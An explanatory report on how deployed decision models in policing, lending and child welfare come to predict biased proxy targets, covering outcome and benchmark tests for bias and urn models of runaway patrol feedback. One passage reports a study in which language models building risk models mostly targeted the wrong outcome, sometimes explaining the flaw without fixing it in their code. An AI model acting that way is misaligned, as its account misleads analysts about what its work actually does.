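# Using real-world outcomes to find and correct biased objectives in deployed decision models

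## How a decision model comes to pursue the wrong target

A decision model is a statistical model whose predictions help an institution decide how to treat people. Judges consult them when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, hospitals use them to select patients for extra care, and banks use them to approve loans. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) report in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that more than 60% of the US population lives in a jurisdiction that uses a risk-assessment tool in pretrial decisions. They add that developers test most of these systems for predictive accuracy, with no mechanism to hold anyone accountable for good results after deployment.

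A model can accurately predict the wrong thing. For example, a model built on police records may predict where officers have stopped people rather than where violations occur. Once a model is in use, people can sometimes find such a mistake by comparing outcomes with what they wanted from the model. In other cases, the model's decisions shape the outcomes people observe, and those outcomes seem to confirm the mistake.

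### Training, deployment and retraining

Developers start from records of past cases. Each record holds features, which are facts available before the decision (such as age, income and earlier convictions), and a recorded outcome, which may differ from what actually happened after the decision. The developers choose a target, also called an objective, which is the quantity they train the model to predict or maximise. Software then adjusts the model until its predictions fit the target as closely as possible on past cases, and the developers check the fit on cases they held back.

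A deployed model takes the features of a new case and returns an estimate, such as a 12% risk that a borrower will default. The institution acts when the estimated risk is above a set threshold, so a bank with a threshold of 10% would refuse this loan. When the bank does lend, it records whether the borrower repays or defaults, and the developers eventually retrain the model on the larger set of records. This creates a feedback loop, a process in which a model's decisions affect the data on which people later judge or retrain it. The bank's data are incomplete from the start, because applicants it refuses have no loan to repay or default on.

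The target in this cycle need not match what the institution cares about. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) points out that decision systems often rest on an unstated assumption that better prediction of a few outcomes will serve the larger goal. For example, a college may reduce the purposes of higher education to the future grades of the students it admits. Usually the thing that matters is not in any database, so developers use a measurable quantity, called a proxy, as the target instead.

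Criminal justice is a clear example. In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), the legal scholar Sandra Mayson writes that most tools described as predicting future crime actually predict future arrest, because nobody has a record of who committed past crimes. In the 2017 national figures she cites, police cleared only 45.6% of reported violent offences and 17.6% of reported property offences by arrest. The gap between crime and arrest also varies by race. Black and white Americans use marijuana at about equal rates, yet police have arrested Black users far more often.

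Even a developer with good data may not know which target to choose. An employer who wants to hire the "best" people has to decide what the model should predict, and *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) notes that this choice can widen or narrow the gap in selection rates between groups.

### Bad predictions and bad targets

A model can fail its users by predicting a sensible target badly or by accurately predicting a poorly chosen one. The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital warning system, had the first and more familiar fault. In an outside evaluation cited by Liu and colleagues, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis even though it raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalized patients. A health-care algorithm had the second fault, because it predicted patients' costs accurately and so understated how ill Black patients were.

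Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) formalize this distinction in *Ground(less) Truth*. They write *Y\** for the outcome that people care about, which nobody observes, and *Y* for the proxy in the data. Developers then build a model in two steps. In the measurement step, they decide how to approximate *Y\** with the information they have. The most common choice, often made without discussion, is to treat *Y* as equal to *Y\**. In the prediction step, they fit a model that predicts this stand-in from a person's features. Held-back data can test only the prediction step, because they contain the stand-in but not *Y\**.

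Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) write in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* that bias from a mismeasured proxy is harder to detect than other kinds. A model with this bias will pass the usual accuracy checks. Better engineering may not help either. According to *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023), adding features can improve a model's predictions of arrests while worsening its predictions of crime.

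The Oracle Test is a useful thought experiment that Guerdan and colleagues take from earlier work on child welfare. We imagine a model that predicts the proxy with perfect accuracy, then ask what concerns remain. Most will be about the target, since the predictions have no errors.

### An example with 1,000 stops and 400 stops

Suppose groups A and B have 10,000 people each. Over a year, police officers stop 1,000 people in group A and find that 50 of them had committed a violation. They stop 400 people in group B and find that 40 had. The hit rate, the share of stops that find a violation, is 5% in A and 10% in B. The base rate is the share of the whole group, checked or not, that has committed a violation. Nobody knows the base rate for either group, because the officers never checked 9,000 people in A and 9,600 in B.

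So far, human officers have made all the decisions. The police department now wants a model that predicts who is likely to have committed a violation, and its files contain three possible targets for that model.

| Target | Group A | Group B | Where the model directs police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether officers stopped the person | 1,000 of 10,000 (10%) | 400 of 10,000 (4%) | A |
| Whether officers found a violation, with everyone they did not stop counted as having none | 50 of 10,000 (0.5%) | 40 of 10,000 (0.4%) | A |
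| Whether a stop found a violation, among stopped people only | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 40 of 400 (10%) | B |

A model trained on past stops reproduces the officers' habits. A model trained on violation counts would also favor A, but A's count is higher only because officers stopped two and a half times as many people there. B has more violations per stop. If the department set a threshold of 7% and knew nothing about people except their group, a model trained on violations per stop would send officers to B and not to A. Each of these models can be perfectly accurate about its own target, so even a model that predicted stops perfectly would still send the police to A.

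Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, prove a general version of this result for police searches. In their model, an officer searches a person when the estimated chance of finding contraband reaches a threshold *c*, but uses a lower threshold, *c* − *τ*, for Black pedestrians, so *τ* measures the officer's bias. As *τ* grows, an algorithm trained to predict searches rates Black pedestrians as riskier, and so does one trained on finds with unsearched people counted as having no contraband. An algorithm trained only on people whom officers searched instead rates Black pedestrians as less risky as *τ* grows, an effect that Rambachan and Roth call bias reversal.

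The reversal comes from cues that officers see but databases omit, such as a person's manner. With a high threshold, officers search only people who seem very suspicious, who carry contraband unusually often. A lower threshold brings in people who seem less suspicious, so the share of searched people carrying contraband falls. Rambachan and Roth checked the results on New York City's stop-and-frisk records for 2008 to 2013, which contain over 350,000 searches. They imitated police forces with different degrees of bias by selectively discarding searches, raising the share of searches of Black pedestrians from 80% to 95%. All three algorithms moved in the predicted directions.

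Violations per stop are therefore a better target than stops or counts, but they may still differ from the base rate of violations in each group. If officers stop people in A almost at random and people in B only on strong suspicion, then 5% is close to the base rate in A, while the base rate in B could be well below 10%. The proofs also assume that officers record what they find without bias, so they don't cover cases where officers plant evidence or deliberately overlook violations.

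### When the decision changes the outcome

Unlike a stop, which does not change whether the person had already committed a violation, many decisions change the outcome that is later recorded. Even an accurate record can then supply the wrong target. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) uses the example of a child-welfare hotline. Staff need to know how likely a child is to come to harm if they do nothing, but the files contain what happened after whatever action the staff took.

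Suppose that 100 families look the same on paper, that each has a 40% chance of a new report if the county leaves it alone, and that services cut that chance to 10%. Staff investigate 80 of the families and provide them with services. There will then be about 16 new reports, 8 from the families that got help and 8 from the 20 that did not. A model trained on all 100 families estimates the risk at 16%, and staff who trust it may turn away families whom services would have helped most. A model trained only on the 20 families that got no help estimates 40%, which is the correct risk without services, provided that staff had no unrecorded reason for leaving those families alone.

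Zhang and Coston tested whether language models avoid this mistake when an analyst asks them to build a risk model. They sent requests to 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic and scored the resulting code. With no hint in the request, none of the six models they tested in August 2026 produced code for the right target in the child-welfare or health-care tasks. Five newer models, tested in September, did so in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of health-care responses. The newer models did much better on an employment task (78%), perhaps because its dataset is famous in research on cause and effect. In 57% of their child-welfare responses, the explanation mentioned the problem but the code did not correct it.

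The newer models wrote suitable code in 1,345 of 1,350 responses when the request described in ordinary language how the intervention affects outcomes and how staff would use the predictions. But someone has to know that this description is needed, and analysts may not object if it is missing. Zhang and Coston cite a randomised study in which 92% of expert analysts adopted the outcome measure that their AI agent was instructed to favour.

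### Five ways for a decision to feed back

Once a model is in use, its decisions can reach back into almost every stage of the process that produced it. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, sort the possibilities by the stage that the decision affects. Lending can show all five:

- **Sampling loop:** the decision changes who turns up. Members of a group that the bank often refuses stop applying.
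- **Individual loop:** the decision changes the person. A loan, or the lack of one, alters someone's real ability to repay.
- **Feature loop:** the decision changes what the data show about the person. Repayment raises a credit score.
- **Outcome loop:** the decision changes the result before anyone records it. A high interest rate, charged because the model predicted default, makes default more likely.
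- **Model loop:** the decision changes which cases enter the training data. The bank learns about repayment only from people to whom it lent.

The police example can create a feedback loop. Suppose the department trains its model on counts of violations and moves all 1,400 stops to group A because A had 50 violations and B had 40. If A's hit rate stays the same, next year's data will contain 70 violations in A and none in B. That would seem to confirm the decision and could push patrols further in the same direction.

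Retraining can reduce a model's error when the new data accurately measure what it is meant to predict, but can add error when the model's own decisions have distorted the data. Pagan and colleagues simulated an online platform that recommends an item to two groups of users and retrains as it goes. In one run, the platform initially underestimated one group's interest in the item. Each recommendation produced a new, accurate observation of what users liked, and this "feature loop" had removed the error after 50,000 steps. In another run, recommending the item made users more likely to click on it, and not recommending it made them less likely to. Through this "outcome loop", the retrained model came to predict clicks, and its predictions drifted from users' real interest by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

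### Detecting, diagnosing and correcting

A loop that feeds outcomes back to the model might detect that the target is flawed, show what is wrong with it, and correct it. Success at one of these steps does not imply success at the next.

In the police example, the wrong target is fairly easy to detect if the department recorded what the stops found. Officers stopped far more people in A, but a stop in B found a violation twice as often, which is a reason to distrust past stops as a target. Records of the stops alone would not show this difference in hit rates.

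The same two hit rates could have more than one cause. Officers may have applied a lower threshold to A. Or they may have let half the violators in A go with unrecorded warnings, in which case the true hit rate in A was 10%, the same as in B, and the fault lies in the recorded outcome. Mayson similarly argues that a gap in arrests between groups can come from skewed enforcement or from a real difference in offending, and that the two call for different responses. Better data can sometimes correct a distorted record, but a real difference in offending will reappear in any accurate prediction. In that case, she would have the authorities respond to risk with support instead of restraint.

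To correct the model, a department needs the base rates as well as an exact account of how its officers went wrong. It can get those rates only by checking people whom its officers would not ordinarily stop. Routine retraining will not provide them, because it fits the model to the target the developers chose at the start. After ten rounds of retraining, a model that predicts stops will still predict stops, though perhaps more accurately.

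## Statistical tests: what the gap between stops and violations reveals

The police department in the stops example knows how many people in each group its officers stopped and in how many of those stops they found a violation. Economists and statisticians have long used such figures to test for bias in human decisions, especially those of police officers, lenders and judges. These tests matter for decision models because developers train many of them on records of human decisions, and auditors can also run the tests on a model's own decisions.

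### Comparing decisions and comparing results

A benchmark test compares how often decision-makers act on each group. Let *G* be a person's group, let *D* = 1 if officers stop the person, and let *Y* = 1 if the person has committed a violation. The vertical bar means "among people with". The test compares two decision rates:

- Pr(*D* = 1 | *G* = A) = 1,000 / 10,000 = 10%
- Pr(*D* = 1 | *G* = B) = 400 / 10,000 = 4%

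The gap may only mean that people in A commit more violations. An analyst can adjust for facts that might justify the difference, such as age or neighbourhood. But analysts rarely know everything the officers took into account, so the adjustment is usually incomplete.

*An Analysis of the New York City Police Department's "Stop-and-Frisk" Policy* (Gelman, Fagan and Kiss, 2007) applied a benchmark test to 125,000 pedestrian stops from 1998 and 1999. Black people made up 26% of the city's population and 51% of those stopped. To allow for differences in offending, Gelman and colleagues compared stops with each group's arrests in the same precinct a year earlier. Relative to those arrests, police stopped Black people 2.5 times as often as white people on suspicion of violent crime and 1.8 times as often on suspicion of weapons offences, but less often for property and drug offences. But arrests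 are only a proxy for offending, so if officers had arrested too many Black people the year before, the test would understate the disparity.

The economist Gary Becker proposed comparing the results of decisions instead. His outcome test, applied to policing, compares hit rates:

- Pr(*Y* = 1 | *D* = 1, *G* = A) = 50 / 1,000 = 5%
- Pr(*Y* = 1 | *D* = 1, *G* = B) = 40 / 400 = 10%

An officer who accepts weaker evidence against people in group A will make more fruitless stops in that group, so a low hit rate suggests a low threshold. In lending, the pattern is reversed, because if a bank demands more of one group, the few members who get loans will repay unusually often. The test is attractive because the analyst doesn't need a record of what the officer or banker saw.

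The analyst needs a result that the decision-maker does not control. In Gelman and colleagues' data, police arrested 1 in 7.9 of the white people they stopped, 1 in 8.8 of the Hispanic people and 1 in 9.5 of the Black people. These rates fit police stopping Black and Hispanic people on weaker suspicion. But police also decide whom to arrest, and Gelman and colleagues acknowledge that the rates would also fit police arresting white people too readily. They therefore treat the arrest rates only as supporting evidence.

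### Why average results can mislead

Becker's argument concerns people at the threshold, whom a decision-maker is only just willing to stop or lend to. But the hit rate is an average over everyone above the threshold, so two groups can have different hit rates even when both face the same threshold, a problem called inframarginality.

*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2025) uses an imaginary bank to show how an outcome test can mislead. The bank lends to every applicant, in either of two groups, who has at least a 50% chance of repaying. In one group 71% of borrowers repay, and in the other only 64% do, because the first group has more applicants far above the threshold, who pull up its average. An outcome test would wrongly conclude that the bank had been stricter with the first group.

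The figures in the stops example could also come from a single threshold. Suppose officers stop everyone whose risk of having committed a violation is at least 5%, and that risk in the two groups looks like this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a risk below 5% (not stopped) | 9,000 | 9,600 |
| People with a risk of 5% (stopped) | 1,000 | 200 |
| People with a risk of 15% (stopped) | 0 | 200 |
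| Expected violations found | 50 | 10 + 30 = 40 |
| Hit rate | 5% | 10% |

These officers treat everyone alike, but the benchmark and outcome tests would both suggest bias against A. The hit rate is higher in B only because half the people stopped there are well above the threshold.

### A theory in which the average is enough

Knowles, Persico and Todd (2001), in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, tried to defend the outcome test with a theory of how drivers respond to police. In their 1999 working paper, a driver who carries drugs gains *u* if police don't search the car and loses *j* if they do. If police search this type of driver with probability *γ*, carrying drugs is worth (1 − *γ*)*u* − *γj* on average, so the driver is indifferent between carrying and not carrying when *γ* = *u* / (*u* + *j*).

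Suppose the gain is $100 and the loss is $900. If officers searched these drivers less than 10% of the time, all of them would carry drugs, and officers would want to search every one. If officers searched more often than that, none would carry drugs, and officers would stop searching them. The search rate therefore settles at 10%. For drivers whose gain is $200, it settles at about 18%.

Officers also have to be indifferent between searching and not searching each type of driver. If they consider the burden of a search equal to 0.3 of the benefit of finding drugs, then 30% of drivers of each type must carry drugs. Officers would always search a type with a higher share and never search one with a lower share. So drivers who look very suspicious and drivers who look harmless are equally likely to carry drugs, and the average hit rate equals the hit rate at the threshold. Police may still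 search one race more often, perhaps because race helps to predict who is tempted to carry drugs. But hit rates will differ by race only if officers find it less burdensome to search one race than another, which is how Knowles and colleagues define prejudice.

Knowles and colleagues applied the test to 1,582 searches on Interstate 95 in Maryland between 1995 and 1999. Black drivers accounted for 63% of the searches but, by one count, only 18% of the drivers on the road. Police found drugs in 34% of searches of Black drivers, 32% of searches of white drivers and 11% of searches of Hispanic drivers. Knowles and colleagues concluded that the figures were consistent with no prejudice against Black drivers. The figures did suggest prejudice against Hispanic drivers, though the data included only 97 searches of Hispanic drivers. Lawyers for the American Civil Liberties Union had drawn the opposite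 lesson from near-equal hit rates in Maryland, arguing that police did not need to search so many more Black drivers to find drugs.

The theory depends on police being able to search any type of driver as often as they like. Dharmapala and Ross (2003) object, in a reply also titled *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, that police never notice most drivers. If officers notice only a share *m* of drivers, the search rate that would leave a driver indifferent between carrying drugs and not carrying them rises to *u* / (*m*(*u* + *j*)). With the same $100 gain and $900 loss, and officers who notice 5% of drivers, that rate is 200%. Officers can search at most 100% of the drivers they notice, so these drivers always carry drugs.

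Average hit rates then depend on how many such committed carriers each group contains. If they are more common among Black drivers, unprejudiced police would find drugs on Black drivers more often than on white drivers, and equal hit rates could conceal prejudice. Dharmapala and Ross found that the Maryland data could fit prejudice against Black men, no prejudice, or prejudice in their favour, depending on which drivers police can deter. Persico and Todd (2008) defended the original model with evidence from Maryland in *Hit Rates Test for Racial Bias in Motor-Vehicle Searches*. But the objection is strong for a busy highway, where officers can stop only a tiny fraction of passing cars.

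### Estimating the threshold directly

Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel dropped the theory about drivers and tried to estimate each group's threshold. In their threshold test, they assume a mathematical form for the spread of risk in each group, then look for the combination of spread and threshold that best reproduces the search and hit rates. In Slate (2017), the test's developers reported that police across the country searched Black and Hispanic drivers on less evidence than white drivers. They estimated that a single standard of evidence might spare minority drivers tens of thousands of searches a year.

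The estimates depend heavily on the assumed form of the model. From only a stop rate and a hit rate, an analyst has to infer the average risk in a group, how widely risk varies and where the threshold lies. Group B's 4% stop rate and 10% hit rate fit the single threshold in the table, but they would also fit a threshold near 10% if everyone officers stopped in B had about that risk. Gaebler and Goel make the same criticism in general terms, arguing that the estimates are sensitive to the form of the model and that the data alone cannot settle them.

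Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2018) found a way to estimate risk among people near the threshold without assuming how risk is distributed among everyone else. Their method compares several decision-makers who receive similar cases more or less by chance. Suppose a court assigns defendants to two judges this way. Of every 100 defendants, the stricter judge releases 60, of whom 12 commit a new offence, and the more lenient judge releases 70, of whom 17 do. If the lenient judge releases everyone the stricter judge would have released, the 10 extra defendants account for the 5 extra offenders, so their risk is 50%. An analyst can repeat the calculation for each racial group and compare the results. Gaebler and Goel call this approach statistically compelling, but it requires near-random assignment and records of who made each decision.

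With a decision model, the margin is often easier to find, because the software can record every score. An auditor can take the cases just above the model's threshold and compare their outcomes by group. Suppose a police model sends officers to people who score 7% or more, and that among those who score 7% to 8%, 3% of group A and 12% of group B turn out to have committed a violation. The department has applied one threshold to the scores, but its threshold for real risk is much lower for A. Gaebler and Goel count this as a double standard even if nobody intended it, and give the example of a bank whose risk estimates consistently understate one group's ability to repay. In such a case, the gap shows a fault in the scores, if the recorded outcome is accurate.

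### When both tests agree

Many institutions have neither random assignment nor recorded scores. For them, Gaebler and Goel propose concluding that there is a double standard only if the benchmark test and the outcome test both indicate one against the same group. The tests agree in lending when a group gets fewer loans but repays them more often, and in policing when officers search a group more often but find contraband less often.

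The rule is guaranteed to be right if, among people in groups A and B with the same true risk, the share who belong to B either never falls or never rises as risk increases. Statisticians call this the monotone likelihood ratio property. Gaebler and Goel expect it to hold when it is about equally hard to tell risky people from safe ones in both groups.

To see why the rule works, suppose that officers use the same threshold for both groups, or a higher one for A. There are two possibilities:

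- If A has the lower base rate, the assumption implies that no larger a share of A than of B lies above any given threshold. Officers therefore search A no more often than B, and the benchmark test shows no bias against A.
- If A has the higher base rate, the assumption implies that people in A who are above a given threshold are, on average, at least as risky as those in B. Searches of A therefore succeed at least as often, and the outcome test shows no bias against A.

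Raising A's threshold further would only reduce the number of searches in A and increase their success rate. So if officers search A more often but with less success, A's threshold must be lower. At least one of the two tests must be right about which group faces the lower threshold. The analyst can't tell which one because the base rates are unknown, but this doesn't matter when the tests agree.

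The single-threshold table shows how the police department could be wrong to conclude from this that its officers used a lower threshold for A. There, B makes up 52% of the people with a risk below 5%, 17% of those at 5%, and all of those at 15%. B's share falls and then rises as risk increases, which breaks the assumption. Gaebler and Goel's 2024 preprint contains a similar case in lending. A bank that uses one 50% threshold lends to 50% of one group, whose borrowers repay 62% of the time, and to 38% of the other, whose borrowers repay 67% of the time. Both tests suggest bias against the group with fewer loans, although there is none. That group has more applicants who are very likely or very unlikely to repay, so loan officers can tell them apart more easily.

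Gaebler and Goel checked the assumption in data on loan applicants, defendants awaiting trial, pedestrians stopped by police and law-school applicants. It held approximately in all four, though they had to estimate risk from incomplete records. They then simulated decisions with many pairs of thresholds. When the combined test was conclusive, it nearly always identified the group facing bias, whereas the outcome test alone often found bias against the group that the simulated decision-makers had favoured. However, the combined test is sometimes inconclusive. When base rates differ widely between groups, as in the law-school data, it detects only severe double standards.

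### California's police searches

Gaebler and Goel applied the combined test to officers' decisions about whom to search in 2.8 million stops that 56 California police agencies made in 2022. In 33 agencies, officers searched Black people more often than white people and found contraband less often when they did. In 32 agencies, the same was true of Hispanic people. Nearly all the other comparisons were inconclusive.

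The outcome test alone would have implied that about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than Black people. Gaebler and Goel consider this implausible because it conflicts with a large body of research on policing. Their argument is reasonable but not decisive, since several of the studies they cite also rely on outcome tests. They also could not check the monotonicity assumption in California, because officers there recorded many details only when they searched someone. Their best evidence for the assumption comes from the pedestrian data, which concern a similar decision in a different place.

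The California result covers searches but not the decision to stop someone. For searches, an analyst knows the exact comparison group, which is everyone officers had stopped. For stops, the comparison group might be the people who live in an area, are there during the day, or spend time outdoors, and each choice gives a different decision rate. The combined test also shows only the direction of the difference between thresholds, not its size.

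A more basic concern is that officers may not follow anything like a threshold. If they search the most suspicious people first, officers who search more often should have lower hit rates, because they also search less suspicious people. Feigenberg and Miller (2022), in *Would Eliminating Racial Disparities in Motor Vehicle Searches Have Efficiency Costs?*, found instead that Texas highway troopers' search rates were unrelated to their hit rates. Abrams and Goonetilleke (2025), in *Stop and Frisk Around the Country*, describe the expected pattern in Florida, but in Harris County, Texas, officers who searched white and Hispanic drivers more often also had higher hit rates. They caution that such comparisons may reflect differences in skill, since officers who are good at spotting contraband may search more.

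The combined test still works in some of these cases. In their *Supporting Information*, Gaebler and Goel extend the proof to officers who have no strict threshold but become more likely to search as risk rises, as long as their sensitivity to risk is similar for both groups. If officers barely respond to risk, it makes little sense to ask what threshold they use. The Texas results would then point to poor judgement as well as unequal treatment. Feigenberg and Miller found that troopers could search all racial groups at equal rates, make the same number of searches overall and find more contraband.

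### Replaying New York's weapon stops

*Precinct or Prejudice?* (Goel, Rao and Shroff, 2016) used much richer records to estimate the risk in each individual stop. New York police officers filled in a form after a stop, giving the place, the time, the suspected crime, a description of the person and the reasons for suspicion. Between 2008 and 2012, they recorded 760,502 stops on suspicion of criminal possession of a weapon. Goel and colleagues chose these stops because the form also showed whether officers had found a weapon, an outcome that leaves less room for discretion than an arrest does.

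A statistical model estimated the chance that a stop would turn up a weapon, using only facts that officers could have known beforehand. It was fitted to 301,513 stops for suspected weapons from 2009 and 2010, then tested on 288,158 from 2011 and 2012. The predicted risks closely matched the actual hit rates. Officers found a weapon, usually a knife, in only 3% of the test stops. In 43% of all test stops, the estimated chance of finding one was at most 1%.

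Officers found weapons on 11% of the white people they stopped, 3.6% of the Hispanic people and 2.5% of the Black people. Much of this gap in hit rates came from where the stops took place. Police made many low-yield stops in high-crime areas, especially in public housing, where most residents were Black or Hispanic. Across the city, the white hit rate was about 4.5 times the Black hit rate, but within the same precinct and type of location it was only about twice as high on average.

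Goel and colleagues then used the model to estimate how often officers would have found weapons if the Black people they stopped had been white and everything else about the stops had been the same. The estimate was 3.8%, compared with an actual rate of 2.5%. This suggests that officers stopped Black people on less evidence than white people in similar circumstances. Officers may have overestimated the risk, or judged it correctly and applied a lower standard, but the records cannot show which.

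Police could also have used the model to make fewer stops. Goel and colleagues ranked the test stops from most to least likely to turn up a weapon. The top 6%, or about 17,000 stops, accounted for half the weapons that officers had found, and the top 58% accounted for 90%. A simple scoring rule worked almost as well. It gave three points for a suspicious object, one for a suspicious bulge and one for the sights and sounds of criminal activity, with a different cut-off for each area. With this rule, officers could have found half the weapons with 8% of the stops. Making only the highest-ranked stops would also have reduced the racial imbalance. Black people were involved in 61% of all weapon stops but 44% of the 10% that the full model ranked highest.

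These results come from replaying old decisions, which can remove stops that officers made but cannot add new ones. "Half of the weapons" therefore means half of those that officers found, which may be a small part of all the weapons people carried in New York. For this reason, Goel and colleagues would apply their rule only to people whom an officer already intends to stop. A department that used the model to choose people from the whole population would be relying on untested predictions.

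The replay also assumes that people would carry weapons as often as before. That may not hold under Knowles and colleagues' theory, because people who no longer expect a search may start carrying them more often. Some evidence from practice suggests that better selection is possible. After court rulings and the election of a new mayor, New York police made 88% fewer weapon stops in the last four months of 2013 than in the same months of 2012, and the hit rate rose from 3% to 11%. Goel and colleagues estimated that the hit rate would have been 17% if officers had made the same number of stops but chosen the ones the model ranked highest.

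### From a threshold to a target

When officers stop one group more often but find violations in a smaller share of those stops, they probably need less evidence to stop its members. This strengthens the case against using their stops as a target. But the tests compare thresholds for a particular outcome, which the analyst has to choose beforehand, and choosing a different outcome can change the result.

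When Goel and colleagues counted only guns, the share of New York's weapon stops with less than a 1% chance of a find rose from 43% to 95%. The published version of Knowles and colleagues' study also qualifies its conclusion for cases where police care only about large drug finds. Abrams and Goonetilleke studied records of over 8 million stops in 16 cities. As frisks became much rarer between 2019 and 2023, the share that turned up a gun rose in almost every city, while the share that turned up any contraband, mostly drugs, barely changed. They infer that officers were trying to find guns, not drugs. If so, an outcome test based on drugs would measure officers against a goal they did not have.

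The law sometimes settles which outcome to measure. US officers may frisk someone only if they suspect the person is armed and dangerous, so whether they find a weapon is a natural measure of whether the frisk was justified. Goel and colleagues use similar reasoning to answer the objection that police use stops to show their presence or gather information. They say that officers gave suspicion of a weapon as their reason for the stops, and that a stop without legal grounds is illegal even if it deters crime.

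Even a department that agrees to target weapons has to decide how much weight to give the harm to people who carry none. Knowles and colleagues accept that police who aim only to maximise finds may search innocent members of one race more often than another, and they call this unfair. Meyer and Gonzalez analysed 98 million traffic stops and estimated that police searched 3.4% to 4.5% of the innocent Black drivers they stopped and 1.9% to 2.7% of the innocent white drivers, according to phys.org's *Racial Bias Is No "False Alarm" in Policing* (2024). A model trained only to find contraband would not be rewarded for reducing these searches, except where they wasted officers' time. If a department's real aim is to prevent violent crime, it will also need to find out whether stops affect violence, which neither the stop rate nor the hit rate measures.

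## Theory: why retraining on a model's own findings runs away

A police department that distrusts its past stops as a target might instead train its model on the violations it finds, retraining each night on that day's finds. In the stops example, a department that relied on such counts moved every stop to group A, and its new data seemed to confirm that choice. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) proved that this feedback can run away even under a gentler rule that divides patrols between districts in proportion to past finds. Their proof models the department's files as an urn of coloured balls, a standard device in probability theory.

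### Two districts and one officer

Suppose a city has two districts, A and B, and one officer, who patrols one of them each day. The urn holds one ball for each crime that officers have found, in the colour of the district where they found it. Each day has three steps:

1. The department draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the district of that colour, and puts the ball back.
2. The officer finds a crime with probability *λ*<sub>A</sub> in district A or *λ*<sub>B</sub> in district B. These are the true crime rates, and they never change.
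3. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds a ball of that district's colour. If not, the urn stays as it was.

Let *p* be the share of balls that belong to A, which is also the chance that the officer goes there. On an average day, the department adds this many balls:

- for A: *p* × *λ*<sub>A</sub>
- for B: (1 − *p*) × *λ*<sub>B</sub>

If the department patrolled both districts equally, each would gain balls in proportion to its true crime rate. Instead, each gains balls in proportion to its crime rate multiplied by its share of patrols. If B has twice as much crime as A but A gets twice as many patrols, both gain balls at the same rate and appear in the files to have equal crime.

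The same thing can happen without software. *A Behavioural Theory of Discrimination in Policing* (Hübert and Little, 2023) models officers who form beliefs from crime statistics but don't fully account for how more policing finds more crime. These officers over-police groups they wrongly believe to be more criminal, even without hostility towards them.

### Equal crime rates

When *λ*<sub>A</sub> = *λ*<sub>B</sub>, the chance that the next find comes from A is exactly *p*, so the share has no tendency to rise or fall, even if it is far from an even split. Chance moves the share most early on, when the urn holds few balls. As the urn fills up, each new ball changes the share less, and it settles near the value it has reached.

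Suppose the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The chance that the first three finds all come from A is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or one in four, and A would then get 80% of patrols. This is the classical Pólya urn, which began in 1923 as a simple model of contagious disease (Renlund, 2010, *Generalized Pólya urns via stochastic approximation*). A's long-run share of patrols follows a Beta distribution set by the starting numbers of balls. With one ball of each colour at the start, every long-run share from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

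A department with more past records will get less random results, but not more accurate ones. If it starts with 50 finds in A and 40 in B, the long-run share of patrols in A averages 56% and will probably lie between 45% and 66%. With 500 and 400 finds, the average is the same, but the likely range narrows to 52% to 59%. So if the old records favour A only because officers used to patrol it more, having more of them makes the imbalance more likely to last.

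### Unequal crime rates

When the rates differ, the share drifts. To keep its share of the urn, A needs a fraction *p* of all new balls. The drift is the difference between the balls that A gains on an average day and the balls it would need:

*pλ*<sub>A</sub> − *p*[*pλ*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *p*)*λ*<sub>B</sub>] = *p*(1 − *p*)(*λ*<sub>A</sub> − *λ*<sub>B</sub>)

Renlund proves that in urns of this kind the share always settles at a point where the drift is zero, which here can only be *p* = 0 or *p* = 1. If crime is even slightly more common in B, the drift is negative everywhere between those points, so A's share falls towards zero. With crime rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, a proportional split would give A 47.6% of patrols, but in the long run B gets practically all of them.

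However, the runaway can be extremely slow. Janson (2024) shows in *Almost sure and moment convergence for triangular Pólya urns* that after *n* draws, the number of balls for the district with less crime, A, is roughly proportional to *n* raised to the power *λ*<sub>A</sub>/*λ*<sub>B</sub>. With rates of 10% and 11%, A's share therefore shrinks only as *n*<sup>−1/11</sup>, so once the share is small, halving it takes about 2,000 times as many patrols. If the department starts with 50 finds in A and 40 in B, it typically takes about 8,000 patrols for A's share to fall from 56% to 50%, and over 13 million for it to fall to a third.

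With rates of 10% and 20%, the drift is much faster. These are the figures for a typical path from the same starting point, leaving out luck:

| Patrols so far | Finds on file in A | Finds on file in B | Share of patrols sent to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 40 | 56% |
| 1,800 | 125 | 250 | 33% |
| 6,800 | 250 | 1,000 | 20% |
| 30,000 | 560 | 5,060 | 10% |

After 1,800 patrols, the department has the proportional split, with a third of patrols in A. But it has no reason to stop there, and further retraining makes the split worse. The same rule can keep the split close to the old records for a very long time when crime rates are similar, and can soon make it more lopsided than the crime rates when they are far apart.

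### Adding crimes that residents report

Police also learn about crime from residents, who may call from either district wherever the officer happens to be. Suppose that these reports arrive at the true crime rates, and that the department gives each find a weight *w*<sub>d</sub> and each report a weight *w*<sub>r</sub>, which add up to 1. The average daily additions are now:

- for A: *λ*<sub>A</sub>(*w*<sub>r</sub> + *w*<sub>d</sub>*p*)
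- for B: *λ*<sub>B</sub>(*w*<sub>r</sub> + *w*<sub>d</sub>(1 − *p*))

The share stops drifting when the additions stand in the same ratio as the balls already in the urn, *p* to 1 − *p*. That condition is a quadratic equation. If B has more crime, write *g* = *w*<sub>d</sub>(*λ*<sub>B</sub> − *λ*<sub>A</sub>) and *h* = *g* + *w*<sub>r</sub>(*λ*<sub>A</sub> + *λ*<sub>B</sub>). The long-run share of patrols in A is then:

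*p* = [*h* − √(*h*² − 4*g* *w*<sub>r</sub> *λ*<sub>A</sub>)] / 2*g*

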